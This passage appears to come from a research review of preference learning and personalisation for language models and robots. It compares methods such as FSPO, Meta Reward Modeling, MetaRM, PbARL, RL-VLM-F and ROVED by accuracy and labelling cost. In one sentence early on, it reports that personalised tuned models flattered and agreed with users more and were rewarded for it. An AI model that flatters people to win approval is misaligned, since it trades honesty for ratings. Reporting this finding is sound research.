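| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings were almost the same as the human ones. So synthetic users may be good enough to show which system people prefer overall, but they are poor at predicting what one person will choose. FSPO doesn't have to copy particular people, but its labels also come from inferring choices from a profile, which is the step that failed here. However, the conversations in PRISM-X were often about values or controversial subjects, and GPT-4o might do better with holidays and hobbies.

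Kirk and colleagues also found little benefit from individual tuning. Compared with the base model, people rated a model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and one that also learned a short embedding for each person 5.8 points higher. Both tuned models flattered and agreed with people more, which people rewarded. Most participants (92%) agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, which is encouraging for any method that stores a person's answers.

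Language models may also be too generous as judges of personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people compare personalised answers with generic ones. They judged the personalised answer no better in 54.6% of cases, even though it drew only on facts that people had marked as relevant. Every language-model judge gave higher scores than the human judges. The human judges were not the users, who might have valued the personalisation more. Still, the result is a reason to put more weight on FSPO's 68% with real people than on its 83% to 90% with GPT-4o.

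### Meta Reward Modeling: a few weights for each person

*One Adapts to Any* uses comparisons from real people and adapts a reward model instead of the language model. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives person $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. Everyone shares the base rewards $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ differ between people. The experiments used just two base rewards, so adapting to someone means finding two numbers.

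MAML's inner update changes only these weights, starting from a shared $w_0$. The outer update then improves both $w_0$ and the base rewards, using other comparisons from the same people.

Suppose the first base reward favours brevity and the second favours detail. (Learned base rewards need not have such clear meanings.) The starting weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and a new user compares two answers:

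| Answer | Brevity | Detail | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The rewards are equal at first, so the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The user chooses B, which scores 1 lower than A on brevity and 2 higher on detail. With a step size of 0.2, one gradient step changes the weights by $0.2 \times 0.5 \times (-1, 2) = (-0.1, 0.2)$, so both weights become 0.5. The predicted chance that the user chooses B rises to 62%.

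The update also changes the ranking of answers the user hasn't seen. Under the starting weights, an answer with scores of 3 and 0 would have beaten one with scores of 1 and 3 by 1.8 to 1.5. It now loses 1.5 to 2.0.

Meta-training gives extra weight to people whose preferences the adapted model still predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from PREFINE's loss, $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the harder half of users from the easier half, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If $\tau$ is 0.7, a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.65 and a loss of 0.4 gets 0.35. This helps people with unusual tastes, but careless answers also produce a high loss, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

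The experiments used data from 1,287 people in PRISM, with about six conversations each, and from 40 people in Reddit TLDR, who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Meta-training used half the people in each dataset. On Reddit TLDR, each of those people supplied 100 or 150 comparisons, and each new person supplied 50 for adaptation. The table shows how often the methods predicted new people's choices correctly.

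| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 | Reddit TLDR, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Best competing method | 64.5% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The improvements over the best competitor are at most one percentage point, and part of that comes from the newer embeddings, the numerical representations of text that the reward model takes as input. Most competing methods used the older embeddings, so the third row is the fairer comparison, with an advantage of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

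Meta-learning seems to help in this design. On PRISM, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when the researchers trained each person's weights separately, and to 64.5% without the emphasis on hard users. But no personalised method in this comparison came near the 82.8% reported for FSPO on PRISM. The two tests may differ in ways that neither paper describes, so FSPO's figure needs replication.

The evaluation only measures how well the personalised rewards predict choices. Nobody used them to generate answers, so it is unclear whether a user would notice a difference of half a point.

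*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the gradient steps with a network that estimates a new person's weights directly. The network also estimates the uncertainty in those weights, which more comparisons reduce.

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) comes closer to transfer between tasks. It uses a person's history in one domain to personalise answers in another, starting from a meta-learned LoRA correction. When it has few or no examples from the new domain, it keeps the correction close to that starting point.

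### MetaRM: keeping up with a changing policy

MetaRM, despite its name, doesn't adapt to individuals. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, designed it for a problem that PEBBLE solves by asking new questions throughout training. As a language model improves, it writes answers unlike those in the original comparisons, and the reward model starts giving them all similar rewards. MetaRM tries to restore the differences without new labels:

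1. Have the current language model write several answers to each question.
2. Take a trial gradient step that moves the rewards for these answers further apart.
3. Measure the usual preference loss on the original human comparisons, using the trial weights.
4. Apply the gradient of that loss to the weights from before the trial step.

The trial step resembles MAML's inner update, but it adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers, and everyone's comparisons stay pooled.

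Dou and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and training the language model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the harmlessness win rate against the original fine-tuned model rose from 44% in the first round to 69% in the third, then fell to 64% in the fourth. For summaries, the win rate peaked at 78% in the fourth round. Human judges gave similar results.

The later declines are not surprising, because step 2 separates the rewards without any information about which answer is better. That information has to come from the original comparisons, which become less relevant as the answers change. The reward model stayed about as accurate on held-out comparisons from the original data, but that doesn't show whether it ranks the newer answers correctly.

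## Comparing human effort with access to source tasks

Wang and colleagues justified PbARL, the method that adjusts a frozen policy's actions, with an argument against other ways of reusing earlier tasks. They wanted robots to adapt to individual people, and in 2024 they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Meta-training a reward model, as Hejna and Sadigh did, takes extra human effort.
2. Reusing stored data, as Julian and colleagues did with their grasping robot, requires access to that data. The café robot of Choi and colleagues needed no old recordings, but its engineers had to know a great deal about the task.
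3. People who adapt robots in real homes and clinics often have no time for meta-training and no access to source data.
4. Robots increasingly come with a trained policy, which anyone can run and record.
5. It is therefore better to leave the policy unchanged and learn an adjustment from the new user's comparisons.

If this is right, saving the new user's time requires either work on the source tasks or access to them.

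### Who does the extra work

Hejna and Sadigh needed no human labels for meta-training because a program computed the labels from known rewards. They also used no scripted experts for two simpler tasks, moving a dot and a jointed arm to hidden goals. The source recordings for these two tasks contained only random movements, and a program used distance from the goal to label 4,000 comparisons for each of 16 dot goals and 12 arm goals.

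Meta-training requires human labour only where nobody can write the rewards, as with personal preferences. To meta-train a feeding robot for new users, a laboratory would need other users as its source tasks, and it has no reward function for how each of them likes to be fed. The objection is therefore stronger for personalisation, which Wang and colleagues were writing about, than for teaching a robot a new task.

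The claim about data reuse is accurate for the grasping robot as Julian and colleagues trained it, but later results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that training it might not have required the old recordings.

Wang and colleagues give no figures on how often people lack source data or reward functions, and this probably depends on who adapts the robot. They write that basic task requirements are often "common and definable", and they trained their own feeding policy on a written reward in a simulator. A company that trains such a policy has the reward and the simulator, and could meta-train once for all its customers. A care home that buys the finished robot has only the policy, so PbARL would suit it much better. The care home would still need some help, because the researchers used simulation to train every personalised policy in their user study.

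They also never tested PbARL against either of the approaches they criticise, so a meta-learned reward might have served users just as well. This test would be fairly easy to run in Assistive Gym, where a simulated user is just a set of six weights. A program could create hundreds of source users, label their comparisons and meta-train a reward model on them. Both methods could then adapt to the same new user with the same 200 comparisons.

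PbARL's clearest saving is on the source tasks, but it may not take less work from the new user. Its simulated experiments used 5,000 comparisons for each user and task, twice the largest number Hejna and Sadigh used for a target task. The people in its feeding study answered 200 each, while Hejna and Sadigh's participants answered 36 to 100 per policy. The feeding study's comparisons taught a manner of feeding and Hejna and Sadigh's taught a goal, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

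### How long 1.5 million comparisons would take

Suppose nobody could write the rewards, and people had to answer all 1.5 million source comparisons in the Meta-World experiments. (Liu and colleagues give the same total in their paper on PEARL.)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. At that rate, 1.5 million answers would take about 1,250 to 2,100 hours. At 4 seconds each, they would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 weeks for one person working full time.

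| Comparisons | Where the number comes from | Time at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ANOLE, one new task | 40 seconds |
| 200 | PbARL, one person | 13 minutes |
| 300 | PrefO2O, three source tasks | 20 minutes |
| 2,500 | Hejna and Sadigh, Sweep Into | 2.8 hours |
| 50,000 | PEBBLE, Sweep Into | 56 hours |
| 1.5 million | Hejna and Sadigh, meta-training | 1,700 hours |

The times for target tasks are probably too low. Hejna and Sadigh's sessions with the expert averaged 9 to 11 seconds per question, including time waiting for the policies to train. Source comparisons don't involve this wait, since people can label stored clips without a break.

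People would also make mistakes that the program didn't. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers would be wrong, which makes 75,000 wrong labels in 1.5 million. Hejna and Sadigh's source labels had no such errors, so their results don't show how well meta-training works when some labels are wrong.

In the 2026 PrefO2O paper, Wang and colleagues write that the original meta-learning experiment assumed "roughly ten thousand preference labels" across ten tasks, which is 150 times too few. Elsewhere they mention thousands of comparisons for each of about ten source tasks, which would total tens of thousands. They most likely overlooked the 25 variations of each task. Ten tasks with 6,000 comparisons each would make 60,000, and "roughly ten thousand" may be a loose version of that. The error matters because one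 person could label 10,000 comparisons in about 11 hours.

### When source labels pay for themselves

A large one-off effort can still be worthwhile if enough later tasks benefit. Let $S$ be the number of source labels, $b$ the number of target labels a task needs without transfer, and $a$ the number it needs with transfer. For $n$ target tasks, people must answer $nb$ comparisons without transfer and $S + na$ with it. The totals are equal when

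$$n = \frac{S}{b-a}.$$

Hejna and Sadigh say PEBBLE needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. If transfer needs one-twentieth as many, or 1,250, it saves 23,750 comparisons on each new task. The total saved would exceed 1.5 million source labels after 64 tasks, or 10,000 source labels after the first task.

| Target task | $b$ | $a$ | Tasks to pay off 1.5 million | Tasks to pay off 10,000 |
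|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open, figures above | 25,000 | 1,250 | 64 | 1 |
| Drawer Open, budgets in the experiment | 20,000 | 1,000 | 79 | 1 |
| Window Close | 4,000 | 200 | 395 | 3 |
| Sweep Into, compared with PEBBLE | 50,000 | 2,500 | 32 | 1 |
| Sweep Into, compared with Bai and colleagues | 4,000 | 1,250 | 546 | 4 |

The last row is only a rough estimate because the two experiments had different settings, but it shows how much the result depends on the method used for comparison. As ordinary preference learning improves, $b$ falls, and it takes longer for the labels saved to make up for a fixed number of source labels. Easy tasks such as Window Close also save few labels, because they need few even without transfer.

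The formula assumes that transfer always works. Suppose it fails on a fraction $q$ of tasks, and people then have to start again without it. The average number of target labels becomes $a + qb$, and the break-even point becomes

$$n = \frac{S}{(1-q)b - a}.$$

If one task in five fails, the first row of the table rises from 64 tasks to 80.

When a program labels the source comparisons, the human effort on source tasks is engineering time. At 4 seconds per answer, transfer saves about 26 hours of labelling on each drawer task. If engineers spent 400 hours (an invented figure) writing rewards and building simulators, they would recover that time after 16 tasks. They might recover it sooner, because a benchmark or an earlier project often provides some of the rewards and simulators.

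It also makes sense to exclude from $S$ any labels that people would have collected anyway. A laboratory that has taught a robot ten tasks with 25,000 comparisons each already has 250,000 labels, and reusing them takes no further human effort. That is a sixth of the number Hejna and Sadigh used, and their experiments don't show whether it would be enough.

### Meta-learning with a few hundred source labels

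At the opposite extreme, a version of Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly on every task in PrefO2O's experiments. Both methods had the same 100 human labels on each source task, but Hejna and Sadigh's also had 100 on the target task, where PrefO2O had none.

This is good evidence that someone with only a few hundred source labels should not use meta-learning in its 2022 form. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the shortage of source data, which seems right, but their test changed several things at once:

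| | Original experiment | Re-test on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 1.5 million | 300 |
| Source reward functions | 250 | 3 |
| Target labels | 200 to 2,500 | 100 |
| Source labels from | A program that made no mistakes | People |

Any of these changes could have seriously harmed performance. MAML has to learn how tasks differ, and three tasks provide few examples of that. A set of 100 labels would fill only three separate batches of 32, the size Hejna and Sadigh used for each update, so the reward model could easily memorise the labels.

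Neither paper tested any number of labels between 300 and 1.5 million. Meta-learning might work well with 50,000 labels and so save labels overall after three drawer tasks, or it might need nearly all of the original 1.5 million. Four of PrefO2O's six authors also wrote the PbARL paper, which criticizes meta-training, so a replication by another group would be useful.

### Letting a vision-language model answer

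A laboratory might avoid human labels on both the source and the target tasks by having a vision-language model make the comparisons. Such a model takes images and text as input and replies in text. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) replaced PEBBLE's human labeller with one. For each comparison, the software picks two images from the robot's practice and gives them to the model with a short description of the goal. The model first describes how the images differ, then chooses the better one or reports no difference. The software discards pairs with no difference and trains the reward model on the rest.

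The experiments used up to 20,000 comparisons for each of three Meta-World tasks, and fewer for four other tasks. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on scripted labels in six of the seven tasks. The exception was folding a cloth, where a limit on access to GPT-4V restricted the researchers to 500 comparisons. On Sweep Into, the model's labels worked better than the scripted ones. The researchers suspect this is because the benchmark also rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which it doesn't need to do to push the cube into a hole.

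To help the model on the Meta-World tasks, the researchers made the robot invisible in the images, started the gripper near the object and moved the camera to show the object clearly. A simulator can hide the robot with a simple setting, but on real hardware, software would have to remove the arm from every image. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated the Meta-World experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results were similar for sweeping and drawer opening but worse for pushing a football into a goal. Two simpler methods that score how well an image or video matches a description did better than in the original paper, so RL-VLM-F's advantage over them is probably smaller than it first seemed.

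In RL-VLM-F, the model mostly made mistakes on pairs of similar images, where a wrong label does less harm. Accuracy also varies between models. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images for each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly more than 70% of the time on every task, while GPT-4.1 nano did noticeably worse on most of them.

Small models can also be strongly biased towards one position. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) presented every pair in both orders, so a consistent model would choose the second image about half the time. On the four Meta-World tasks, at least 80% of the labels favoured the second image and at most 20% favoured the first. Each consistent pair of answers includes one choice of the first image, so at most 40% of the pairs can have received consistent answers. The other 60% or more received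 contradictory answers, half of which are wrong, so overall accuracy can be at most about 70%.

Discarding the contradictory pairs, as Singh and colleagues did for their synthetic users, would remove this bias but require more queries. The tested models are also small or fairly old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

A few labels on the target task can sometimes work better than labels transferred from source tasks. The method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* spreads such labels to similar clips, and between 93% and 97% of its pseudo-labels were correct on three Meta-World tasks. On Sweep Into, only 67% were correct, close to PEARL's 68% to 70%, so that task seems to be hard for quite different methods.

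RL-VLM-F is also limited to preferences that a single image can show. A photograph of a spoon near a user's mouth doesn't show how fast the spoon is moving or how hard it will press. Video would help with speed, but the user would still have to describe the preference in words.

### Asking the expensive labeller only when necessary

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, combine cheap automatic labels with a smaller number of reliable ones. Their method, ROVED, uses an embedding model, which turns images and sentences into vectors that lie close together when their meanings match. The reliable labels come from an "oracle", which can be a person or a large vision-language model. After an initial 250 oracle labels, the procedure is as follows:

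1. Score every frame of a clip by how closely it matches a sentence such as "open the door". The clip with the higher total gets the preference.
2. Check this label against the reward model. If the reward model finds the label plausible, keep it. If it gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, reverse the label.
3. Treat the remaining pairs as uncertain and send some of them to the oracle, up to 32 in each round.
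4. Use the oracle's answers to train the reward model and two small networks that adjust the embeddings. These networks also learn to predict which action led from one frame to the next.

On most of eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. The savings were larger on harder tasks, at about 64% for pressing a button, 67% for sweeping and 80% for opening a drawer. ROVED also beat two more label-efficient methods when all three had the same number of oracle labels. Training on the embedding model's scores alone did not produce useful policies, so the savings depend on a reliable labeller for the difficult cases.

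ROVED can also transfer what it has learned to a new task by starting with the adjusted embeddings from an earlier one. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by transferring from opening a door to opening a drawer, and from closing a window to opening it. In the best case, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 2,500 oracle labels on the new task instead of 25,000, or 90% fewer. The smallest reduction was 75%.

The window experiment involves the kind of reversal that could mislead PEARL. ROVED has some protection because the new task comes with a new sentence specifying the outcome the embedding model should favour. But two pairs of closely related tasks are a small test, and neither pair involved a person's preference for how a task is done.

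Ghosh and colleagues call the 75% to 90% savings cumulative, although the figures appear to count only labels on the new task. For example, if each task needed 25,000 labels with PEBBLE, and ROVED saved 50% on the first and 90% on the second, the total saving would be 70%. That would still be a good result, and the only source labels the laboratory would have to collect are those needed to teach the first task. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who or what served as the oracle in these experiments, but it was probably a program, since they ran PEBBLE with up to 30,000 comparisons.

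Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle on a few tasks, where ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 comparisons as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. Gemini took about 5 seconds per answer, so it was no faster than Christiano and colleagues' contractors. At that rate, 20,000 answers take 28 hours if the software requests them one at a time, though nobody has to be present. The embedding model labels a pair in less than 0.009 seconds. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as more than a thousand times faster, but the two figures give a factor of about 560.

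### The methods side by side

The table covers the main methods for robots and language models. "Program" means a scripted labeller or a simulator's measurements. Where a study used both a program and people, the target column gives both numbers.

| Method | Source labels | Target labels | Needed from source tasks | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, Meta-World | 1.5 million | 200 to 2,500; 64 or 100 with a person | Clips and labels, here from known rewards and scripted experts | Program; one person on target tasks |
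| Hejna and Sadigh, dot and jointed arm | 64,000 and 48,000 | 36 and 48 | Random clips, known rewards | Program on source tasks; people on target tasks |
| Ren and colleagues, ANOLE | Generated from rewards | 10 | Reward functions, simulator | Program; one person on target tasks |
| Xu and Zhu, POEM | Generated from rewards | Up to 10 | Reward functions, simulator | Program |
| Yang and colleagues, FB-PbRL | None | 200 to 2,000 | Recordings of free exploration | Program |
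| Julian and colleagues | None | None, but up to 800 new grasps | Policy, about 600,000 grasps | Nobody; reward for successful grasps |
| Choi and colleagues | None | 100 | Written reward terms, simulator | Five people |
| Liu and colleagues, PEARL | 6 | None | Labelled clips from one task | Program |
| Wang and colleagues, PrefO2O | 200 or 300 | None | Labelled clips from two or three tasks | People |
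| Wang and colleagues, PbARL | None | 5,000; 200 with people | Trained policy | Program; eight people |
| Marta and colleagues, FLoRA | 500 to 20,000 | 20 to 400 | Trained reward model | Program |
| Verma and colleagues, PREFINE | None | 120 sorted recordings | Trained policy | Program |
| Singh and colleagues, FSPO | About 1.4 million examples | 8; 9 with people | Synthetic users | Language models; 50 people |
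| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit summaries | 2,000 or 3,000 | 50 | Other people's comparisons | People |
| *RL-VLM-F* | None | Up to 20,000 | Nothing | Vision-language model |
| Ghosh and colleagues, ROVED with transfer | Those used to teach one related task | 2,500 in the best case | Adjusted embeddings | Not stated |

The idea of a trade-off between human effort and access to source tasks fits some of these methods well. ANOLE, POEM and Hejna and Sadigh's method need fewer labels on each new task after a lot of work on the source tasks, while FB-PbRL needs no source tasks but uses far more target-task labels than ANOLE or POEM.

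PrefO2O is the clearest exception. It needs about 20 minutes of labelling on the source tasks and none on the target task, although it still requires related source tasks and a simulator for practice. PEARL uses even fewer labels, but it needs competent recordings of the target task, and the table's label columns don't include the work of producing them.

RL-VLM-F needs no human labels or source tasks, but it takes more computing time and gives less control over the result. That is probably a good trade-off for a robot that has to open a drawer, but a poor one for the feeding robot.

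PbARL requires little on the source side but has no way to reduce human effort on the target side. Each new user has to answer about 200 comparisons, however many people the robot has already served. With a thousand users, that is 200,000 answers, or about 220 hours at 4 seconds each. A method that learned from earlier users could reduce this effort, much as *One Adapts to Any* does for readers of summaries, but someone would have to collect and store those users' answers.

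Most of the robot results in the table rely on feedback from programs. The human tests in Hejna and Sadigh, Ren et al., Choi et al., and the PbARL paper had only 18 participants in total.
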